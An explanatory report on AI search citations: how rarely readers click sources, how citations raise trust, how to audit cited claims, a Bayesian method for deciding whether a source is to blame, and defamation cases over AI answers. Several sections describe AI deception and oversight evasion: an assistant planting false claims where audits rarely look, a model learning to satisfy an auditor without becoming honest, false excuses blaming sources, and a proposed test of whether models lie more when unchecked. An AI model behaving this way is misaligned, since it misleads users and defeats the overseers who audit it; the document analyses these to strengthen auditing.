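The clearest measurement comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March 2025, 900 US adults who let the researchers record their browsing ran 68,879 different Google searches, about 18 per cent of which produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1 per cent of their visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent on pages without a summary.

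The 1 per cent may be a little low, because the count covers only the first three links in each summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical model to the same data. After accounting for the type of query and each person's habits, the researchers still found that people were less likely to click a search result when a summary appeared. They make no causal claim, because the summaries were not assigned at random.

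Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Sends 23% Of Queries To The Open Web* reports an analysis of browsing data by the software company SparkToro, in which 68 per cent of US Google searches between January and April 2026 ended without a click. The share with at least one click fell from 41 per cent in 2024 to 32 per cent in 2026, though the two years' data come from different panels. The figures cover Google searches in general and don't separate clicks on sources cited in AI answers from other clicks.

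Surveys give much higher figures. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers*, half of the people who use AI search features daily click through to a cited source. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, describes a UK study in which 26 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer. The surveys partly measure something else, because they count people or intentions rather than visits. Someone who clicks on 1 per cent of visits has an even chance of clicking at least once in 69 visits. People may also overstate how careful they are.

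Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Of these, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 14 said always and 39 said never. Looking for more information online was among their most common methods. An online search can show whether Norvane recalled its refrigerators, but not whether the trade site reported a recall.

Even people who have been asked to judge an answer rarely open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked ChatGPT's references most often, at a rate of about 12 per cent, yet they generally rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) tested four ways of displaying sources, and a version without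 sources, on 394 people. Average clicks per person ranged from 0.32, when hovering over a citation brought up a preview, to 0.85, when people had to expand a list to see the details.

The work of checking may explain some of this. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found an average of nine citations in the answers from four AI search engines that cited anything in the text. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people with fact-checking tools averaged six verdicts on a data-driven article in 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict. At that pace, checking a report with 200 claims would take 13.5 hours.

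### Whether false citations also raise trust

Citations can make an answer more convincing even when nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with no citations, one or five. The citations were either web pages relevant to the answer or web addresses taken at random from other participants' questions.

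After adjustment for demographic differences, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. An answer with random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points higher than one with none, a small difference that the main regression doesn't test separately. Five citations didn't raise trust significantly more than one did. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

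Participants checked citations in 9.8 per cent of the answers that had them, where checking meant only hovering over a citation to see its address. They trusted the answers they checked less, perhaps because they checked the ones they already doubted. Answers whose random citations they had checked received an average trust rating of 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. But seeing a random citation did not measurably reduce their trust in the chatbot's later answers, so catching an assistant in one bad citation may do little to change how much people trust it afterwards.

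Even the relevant citations played no part in producing the answers, because the researchers' software found them by searching the web after GPT-4 had replied. Participants gave the chatbot credit for sources it had never used, and they could not have discovered this by clicking on the citations or reading carefully.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger, preregistered experiment with 4,927 US participants. Reference links raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. When the researchers replaced one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one, trust was 0.021 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Participants spent about six seconds longer on answers with links but showed no sign of noticing the bad ones. Ding and colleagues' participants may have reacted more strongly because all the citations in their random condition were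 irrelevant.

A newer experiment by Warren and colleagues comes closer to a dispute, because its 5,151 participants eventually learned whether the chatbot had been right. Labels showing sources or confidence slightly affected first impressions, but the effects disappeared once people knew the correct answer. So displaying sources didn't soften people's judgment of the chatbot after an error. The experiment isn't a direct replication of the earlier work, and the chatbot never tried to blame its sources.

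Readers who do check may not be checking independently. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy but did not make participants feel they needed to check them. When participants did check facts, they often turned to the same sources as Copilot. If one of those sources is wrong, checking against it will confirm the mistake.

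### What other checkers can see

An operator can check citations automatically before delivery or audit a sample afterwards. It can also give an outside auditor access to its logs. The choice affects what evidence the checker has and what incentives it faces.

| Checker | What it can see | What it can miss | Whose interest it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The answer and the page as it is now | Whether the assistant opened the page, and what it said then | The reader's own, at a cost of several minutes per claim |
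| Automatic check | Every claim and the text the model received | Sources the answer didn't depend on, and the judge's own errors | Users, if failures block the answer, but the operator sets the pass mark |
| Operator's sampled audit | Logs, snapshots and repeat runs | Claims outside the sample | The operator, which wants to fix faults but may prefer not to publish them |
| Outside auditor | The records the operator provides | Anything the operator didn't record or withholds | Users and the public, if the auditor's income doesn't depend on a good result |

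Only an automatic check can cover every answer before the reader sees it. The judge's instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, show how to make such a check useful for deciding blame. The judge must rely on the supplied passages and give separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. Other sources can help establish the fact, but they don't count in favor of the original citation. A page that fails to load doesn't count as a contradiction.

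The operator should show readers the relevant passage as well as the verdict. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking data that an AI had extracted from documents: the full source, retrieved passages, and explanations written by a language model. The explanations let people check quickly but made them less likely to detect errors.

Auditing a sample of claims allows more demanding tests, such as removal tests. The operator can run these because it has the model and the stored input. An outsider with only the published answers can compare claims with the cited pages, but *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of retrieval. The assistant may have visited pages it didn't cite, including one with Norvane's denial.

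An outside auditor therefore needs the logs, and should choose the sample without the operator's help, since the operator could offer only its best answers. The auditor should draw the sample after the assistant has written its answers, and check the logs against a hash that someone outside the company already holds.

### How many claims to check

If a share *p* of claims is unsupported and an auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one unsupported claim is:

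**P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If one claim in nine is unsupported, roughly the rate Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI Overviews, a randomly chosen claim has an 8/9 chance of being supported. The chance that ten such claims are all supported is (8/9)¹⁰, or 31 per cent, so checking ten gives a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one unsupported claim.

| Faults among the claims | Random checks | Chance of finding at least one |
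|---|---|---|
| One in nine | 10 | 69% |
| One in a hundred | 10 | 9.6% |
| One in a hundred | 299 | 95% |
| A single one in a report of 200 claims | 20 | 10% |
| A single one in a report of 200 claims | 190 | 95% |

The last two rows use a simpler calculation because the auditor never checks the same claim twice. Checking 20 of 200 claims gives a 10 per cent chance of including the bad one. All these figures assume that the checker recognizes every fault it sees. A checker that misses one fault in five would lower that chance to 8 per cent.

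Random audits are good at measuring general sloppiness. If an auditor checks 400 random claims and finds that 11 per cent are unsupported, the true rate is probably between about 8 and 14 per cent. That margin is nearly the same for an operator with 100,000 claims as for one with 100 million. The auditor should take the claims from many reports, because one misread page can leave several claims in the same report unsupported.

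A rare, deliberate falsehood is much harder to catch than frequent careless errors. Suppose an assistant deliberately misattributes one claim in a report of 200, and about 22 others are unsupported through carelessness. An auditor who checks 20 claims at random will find about two of the careless errors but has only a one-in-ten chance of finding the deliberate one, and even then may not be able to tell it from the others.

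An auditor is more likely to catch an assistant that does this repeatedly. If the assistant plants one such claim in each of 50 reports and the auditor checks 20 claims in every report, the chance of catching at least one is 99.5 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). A pattern, such as errors that always favour the same company, would also be easier to see across 50 reports. But by then an investor may already have sold shares because of the first such claim.

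### Weighting the sample by stakes

The auditor can improve the odds within a single report by checking consequential claims more often. Suppose 20 of the 200 claims could persuade someone to sell shares, and the other 180 are background. The auditor can use 15 of the same 20 checks on the first group and 5 on the second.

A false claim in the high-stakes group now has a 75 per cent chance of being selected, while one in the background has a 2.8 per cent chance. If a deliberate misattribution has an 80 per cent chance of being in the high-stakes group, the auditor has about a 61 per cent chance of finding it, up from 10 per cent. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in the report, the chance of finding it stays at 10 per cent.

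The auditor can't read the overall error rate from a weighted sample. Suppose 6 of the 15 sampled high-stakes claims and 1 of the 5 sampled background claims fail. The raw failure rate is 7 out of 20, or 35 per cent. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 8 failures among the 20 high-stakes claims and 36 among the 180 background claims, or 22 per cent overall. That estimate is very rough because most of it is extrapolated from five claims. An operator that wants a reliable average should run a separate random audit across many reports.

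Someone other than the assistant has to rate how much is at stake in each claim, because the assistant could label a damaging claim as background. Every claim should also have some chance of being audited. If auditors never checked background claims, an assistant could learn this and put false claims there with the least risk of being caught.

### Whether the prospect of an audit changes behaviour

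People may behave better when they expect an inspection, because they remember the last one or fear the next. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, so an audit can't change its later answers unless the operator retrains it, changes its instructions or includes the audit result in its input. The effects of audits through training and during use therefore need separate tests.

In training, an audit can change what the model learns by lowering the reward for bad citations. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for any citation that passes the entailment test and 0 for admitting that there is no source. An auditor compares one answer in ten with the retrieval log and deducts 5 points if the model never opened the cited page. Citing an unopened page still earns 0.5 points on average (1 − 0.1 × 5), so training continues to reinforce it. The deduction has to exceed 10 points before admitting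 that there is no source scores higher. Software can easily compare a citation with a log, so the developer would do better to check every answer, and then any deduction above 1 point is enough.

Training can also teach a model to satisfy the auditor without becoming more honest. In OpenAI's experiment with a weak grader, this happened with the model's answers but not with its confessions. A model penalized only for citing pages it never opened could learn to open a page and then ignore it. To discourage that, the developer would have to include removal or alteration tests in training.

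Once a model is in use, the prospect of an audit can affect it only through its input, such as a notice that an auditor may compare its citations with the log. The experiments by Guo and colleagues offer indirect evidence that such a notice might help, because agents reported more of their failures when told not to guess and to report anything abnormal. But those instructions told the agents what to do, so the improvement doesn't show that they were responding to a risk of being caught.

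In Anthropic's test with planted search results, the testers created a related condition by telling the model that users wouldn't see those results. A test of deterrence would give a model the same pages and questions under three sets of instructions. One would ask for accurate citations, another would add that an auditor will check them, and a third would add that nobody will. Any difference between the last two would show the effect of the expected audit, separately from the request for accuracy. The tester should score the citations against the logs, because a model that expects an audit might write more cautiously or add more links without citing more accurately.

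If a model cites more carefully when there are signs that its answers will be checked, staged tests will make it look more reliable than it is in ordinary use. Auditors can avoid this by sampling stored answers to real users, since nothing indicated at the time which answers they would choose. Announcing such audits may still influence the operator, which remembers the last result and decides whether to retrain the model.

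## Deciding whether the source is to blame

An investigator looking into a disputed claim may have a log entry, a verdict on whether the cited source supports the claim, and the result of a removal test. Any of these can be wrong. To decide whether the source is to blame, the investigator has to consider them in a sensible order and judge how much they prove together.

### Five questions and their verdicts

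| Question | Verdict if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the assistant open the source before answering? | Unopened source: the excuse is false, and the source is not to blame |
| 2. Did the source say this? | Misreported source: the publisher is not to blame for anything it didn't say |
| 3. Did the answer depend on it? | Unused source: the publisher made the same error but did not cause this one |
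| 4. Was it a reasonable choice, given what was available at the time? | Poorly chosen source: the publisher and the assistant share the blame |
| 5. Does the assistant's later account match its record? | False account, whatever the answers to the other questions |

If the answers to questions 1 to 4 are all yes, the assistant relied on the source honestly and the source is to blame. If an investigator can't answer a question from the records, the verdict is "not established", which they shouldn't treat as a no.

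Question 5 needs a separate verdict because an assistant can obtain a claim honestly and still misstate its sources. Suppose it reasonably relied on the trade site's report of a Norvane recall, then told the investor that two newspapers had confirmed the story. If the log records that it opened only the trade site, the site is to blame for the recall claim and the assistant for the invented confirmation.

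A Delaware court considered a dispute over such an account in July 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), a post on a blog run mostly by law professors, quotes the ruling at length. Starbuck is suing Google over AI answers that accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and Google doesn't contend that the accusations are true. He alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he can't accuse the AI of routinely misrepresenting the truth and then rely on its admission.

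Judge Meghan Adams let the allegation stand because, at this stage, Delaware law requires only that the alleged facts be possible. Someone deciding what actually happened should be stricter. A model has no count of the people who received an answer unless software supplies one, so an investigator would need Google's usage records.

### Working the Norvane case

An investigator can rarely answer every question in a dispute with certainty, but can combine uncertain answers using *Bayes' rule*. To apply it, the investigator multiplies the starting probability of each case by the chance of seeing the evidence in that case, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

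The figures below are illustrative. A real investigator would take them from audits of the same assistant. The "Start" column shows how 1,000 hypothetical disputes like the investor's are divided among the five cases. Each later column gives the number of disputes expected to also produce the evidence named in its heading.

| Case | Start | Log shows page opened | Support check passes | No warning signs in record | Claim disappears on removal |
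|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened source | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misreported source | 250 | 250 | 25 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Unused source | 150 | 150 | 135 | 81 | 16.2 |
| Poorly chosen source | 200 | 200 | 180 | 36 | 32.4 |
| Honest reliance | 300 | 300 | 270 | 243 | 218.7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 610 | 375 | 271.8 |
| Probability of honest reliance | 30% | 33% | 44% | 65% | 80% |

A trusted log shows that the assistant opened the article before answering, which rules out the 100 cases in which it never opened the source. The share of cases involving honest reliance therefore rises to 300 of the remaining 900, or 33 per cent.

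**The support check.** The judge passes 90 per cent of sources that support the claim and 10 per cent of those that don't. It passes 25 of the 250 misreported sources and 90 per cent of the rest, so honest reliance rises to 270 of the 610 remaining disputes, or 44 per cent. If the article had failed the check, the four remaining cases would have accounted for 225, 15, 20 and 30 disputes. Honest reliance would have fallen to 30 of 290, or 10 per cent, and a misreported source would have been the most likely explanation, at 78 per cent.

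**Warning signs.** The article passed, so the investigator next reads the saved search results and finds no warning signs about it. The chance of finding none is 0.6 if the source was misreported or unused, 0.2 if it was poorly chosen and 0.9 if the system honestly relied on it. The 0.2 allows for warnings that the investigator missed, and the 0.9 for harmless details mistaken for warnings. Multiplying 25, 135, 180 and 270 by these chances gives 15, 81, 36 and 243. The probability of honest reliance is now 243/375, or 65 per cent.

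In the removal test, a tester deletes the article from the model's input, and the recall claim disappears from the answer. The chance of the claim disappearing is 0.3 for a misreported source, because the assistant may have misread the article as a recall notice. It is 0.2 for an unused source, since answers vary from run to run, and 0.9 for the other two cases. The numbers become 4.5, 16.2, 32.4 and 218.7, so the probability of honest reliance rises to 218.7/271.8, or 80 per cent.

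The warning signs come before the removal test in the calculation because reading a saved record takes less computation than running the model again. The order does not affect the final result.

Most of the other 20 per cent is a 12 per cent chance that the assistant chose its source poorly. Adding this to the 80 per cent chance of honest reliance gives a 92 per cent chance that the source made the claim and the assistant relied on it. The investigator can therefore be more confident that the excuse is accurate than that the assistant is free of blame.

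A different result at either of the last two steps would have changed the verdict. If the record had contained Norvane's denial and the investigator had counted it as a warning, a poorly chosen source would have been the most likely case at that point, at 61 per cent, with honest reliance at 11 per cent. If the record had been clean but the claim had remained after the source was removed, an unused source would have been the most likely case, at 63 per cent, with honest reliance at 24 per cent.

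The result also depends on the starting figures. If honest reliance had started at 10 per cent, with the other cases scaled up in proportion, the same evidence would have raised it only to 52 per cent. The multiplication also assumes that the tests' errors are independent. A garbled snapshot could mislead both the support judge and the person looking for warnings, and their two results together would then be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

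### The same case with an incomplete log

Suppose instead that the logging software misses three in ten of the pages the assistant opens, and that it has no entry for the recall article. A complete log would have proved that the assistant never opened the page. With this log, all 100 unopened sources would lack an entry, but so would 30 per cent of the opened ones:

| Case | Start | No entry in the log | Today's page passes the support check |
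|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened source | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Misreported source | 250 | 75 | 7.5 |
| Unused source | 150 | 45 | 40.5 |
| Poorly chosen source | 200 | 60 | 54 |
| Honest reliance | 300 | 90 | 81 |
| Total | 1,000 | 370 | 233 |
| Probability of honest reliance | 30% | 24% | 35% |

The missing entry raises the probability of an unopened source only from 10 to 27 per cent, so an investigator who took it as proof would be wrong almost three times out of four.

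Without an entry there is probably no snapshot either, so the investigator has to test the page as it is now. The figures in the last column are based on the assumptions that half of the unopened sources make the claim, which gives them a 50 per cent chance of passing, and that the page hasn't changed. Honest reliance rises only slightly, to 35 per cent. The investigator can't check the search results for warnings or repeat the run with the original text, so the verdict has to be "not established".

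A smaller gap in the log does less damage. If the log contains the article and its snapshot but not the other search results, the investigator can't check for warnings. After the removal test, the probability of honest reliance is then 55 per cent instead of 80, and the probability that the assistant chose its source poorly is 37 per cent. Together, these still give a 92 per cent chance that the assistant relied on a source that made the claim. An operator that doesn't save search results can therefore still defend its assistant's excuse, but can't show that the assistant chose its source well.

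### What a refuted excuse leaves open

A log entry can show that an excuse is false without showing why the assistant gave it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes an AI system trained to play the negotiation game Diplomacy that went offline for about ten minutes. When it returned, it explained its absence by telling another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The outage proves the excuse false, but the system may have had no information about the outage and may just have produced the kind of message that human players send after a silence.

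Many cases together can reveal a pattern that is invisible in a single case. Suppose an assistant regularly compares Norvane with a competitor, and auditors find 20 misreported sources, with 17 of the errors favouring the competitor. If each error were equally likely to favour either company, 17 or more would favour the competitor about 0.13 per cent of the time. Chance is a poor explanation, but an innocent cause remains possible. The competitor may publish more press releases, for example, so the search returns more favourable text about it.

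A tester can check this by swapping the two companies' names throughout the stored pages and running the model again. If the errors now favour Norvane, they depend on the content of the pages. If they still favour the competitor, the cause is more likely the model or its instructions. In that case, a person may have intended the errors, such as an employee who told the assistant to favour an advertiser. Investigators can look for evidence of this in the instructions and the company's correspondence.

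If a model blamed its sources only when no log existed, that would be stronger evidence about the model itself. Suppose testers challenge a model about 200 errors that didn't come from any retrieved page. They tell it that a log exists in a random half of the conversations and that no log exists in the other half. If it blames a page 10 times out of 100 in the first group and 40 times out of 100 in the second, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 41.

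The model must know about the log but not see its contents. Otherwise it could give better answers in the first group just because it had more information. Comparing ordinary conversations from operators with and without logs proves little, because some operators may feed the log back into the model's input, which would also give it more information.

Such a result would show that the model's excuses depend on whether anyone can check them, which careless reading or ordinary confabulation wouldn't readily explain. It would be strong evidence of deception as Chen and colleagues use the term, since they define deception by its effects and benefits. But it wouldn't show that the model had a conscious aim. The model might have learned the pattern from people, who also make fewer false excuses when someone can check them.

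### Wolf River Electric's dispute with Google

A Minnesota lawsuit depends on what the pages cited by an AI Overview said. The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) reproduces the overview, which employees of the solar installer found in September 2024. The overview began "According to recent news reports" and stated that the Minnesota Attorney General was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says there was no such lawsuit and that none of the four cited pages reported one.

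| Page cited in the Overview | What Wolf River alleges about it |
|---|---|
| *Minnesota Star Tribune* article on hidden fees in solar sales | Does not report a state lawsuit against Wolf River |
| Review on Angie's List | Is not a news report and mentions no such lawsuit |
| Attorney General's own publication, April 2022 | Lists ten solar-related parties to a lawsuit and never mentions Wolf River |
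| KROC News article, April 2022 | Names the companies sued and never mentions Wolf River |

These are allegations, but they are easy to test because they concern published text. If they are true, the answer to question 2 is that Google's system misreported its sources, and Google can't blame the newspapers. Only Google's records could show whether the system had read all four pages, which is question 1.

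The Overview also has to be split into separate claims. In its point-by-point list for the *Star Tribune* article, Wolf River denies that the article mentions a state lawsuit or misleading promises about savings, but not that it mentions hidden fees or high-pressure selling. The article might therefore support part of the Overview even if it contradicts or omits the central accusation.

Other searches produced different versions, with one Overview dating the lawsuit to April 2022 and another to March 2024. The inconsistency suggests that Google's system was assembling the story anew each time instead of copying one mistaken report.

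The company says it lost business because of the error. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that customers who cancelled had read in Google's results that Wolf River had settled such a lawsuit. Wolf River's lawyers put the damage in 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated the total at $110 million to $210 million.

The court has not yet tested those figures or the cited pages. Google tried to move the case to federal court in June 2025, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that the 30 days began in March 2025, when Google received a letter demanding far more than the $75,000 minimum for federal court. That ruling is the last widely reported step in the case, and it didn't address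 what the sources said.

James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, makes a similar allegation in an Illinois lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that an AI Overview in May 2025 said he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia", and that Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its articles, so anyone can check his claim without Google's logs. A judge allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October.

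World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗* reports that Keene did spend 17 months in prison for a marijuana-related offence, alongside a suspected serial killer. Google's system may have combined information about the two men. The same error could explain Wolf River's case, since two of the cited pages are about other solar companies.

### How the law treats a speaker who repeats a source

Under the common law of defamation, someone who repeats a false accusation is generally liable as if they had made it themselves. Naming the source is not in itself a defence, although the law protects some kinds of repetition, such as fair and accurate reports of court proceedings. A newspaper that prints "a trade site reports that Norvane hid a dangerous fault" can't escape liability just because the site did report it.

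The source still matters when a court decides whether the speaker was at fault. In the United States, a private person usually has to prove at least negligence, and a public figure has to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. A newspaper that relied on a reputable news agency may not have been negligent, but its defence would be weaker if it ignored a credible denial in the same search results. This kind of fault resembles question 4.

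Section 230 also stops US courts from treating online companies as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A search engine can therefore link to a defamatory article without being liable for it. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) that Section 230 doesn't protect a company whose AI system makes an accusation that isn't in the source text, because the company has then contributed to the unlawful content.

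The answer to question 2 may therefore determine which rules apply. Volokh observes in *Large Libel Models Strike Again* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that plaintiffs in AI cases usually claim that the system composed the inaccurate allegation, not that it repeated somebody else's. In the Norvane case, the assistant would have composed the claim if it turned an article about inspections into a recall story. If it quoted a false recall story, it would have repeated the claim, and its operator would have a better argument under Section 230.

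The law is less clear about an assistant that rewrites a false story in its own words. Henderson and colleagues distinguish systems that only quote from those that retrieve text and generate an answer, and conclude that any Section 230 analysis depends on the technical details. The model also may not have used the source. An operator could point to an article making the same accusation, but a removal test might show that the model would have made the accusation without that article.

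In May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI Overviews that tied two publishers to scams. The court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and that none of the linked pages made the connection, so it treated the accusations as Google's own statements. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court answered that a reader's ability to disprove a statement by further research doesn't normally remove liability for it.

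A Georgia court gave more weight to the reader's opportunity to check the answer when it dismissed *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court relied partly on the facts that ChatGPT had warned the journalist it couldn't open the document he asked about, that he had his own copy, and that he quickly recognized the answer as false. If ChatGPT had later blamed that document, its warning would have settled question 1 against it. A Google user who sees a confidently worded summary with four links may get no warning and have no reason to doubt the summary.

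Courts also don't have to decide what the AI intended, because actual malice concerns what the company knew, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out. Keene, whom the court treats as a limited public figure, is trying to prove actual malice from what happened after he complained. He alleges that Google privately apologized in 2025 for an unknown error by its AI and that false Overviews about him still appeared in September 2026. After such a complaint, an operator that keeps logs and snapshots can easily check whether the cited page made the accusation. If it didn't and the operator leaves the answer online, the plaintiff has evidence about what people at the company knew.
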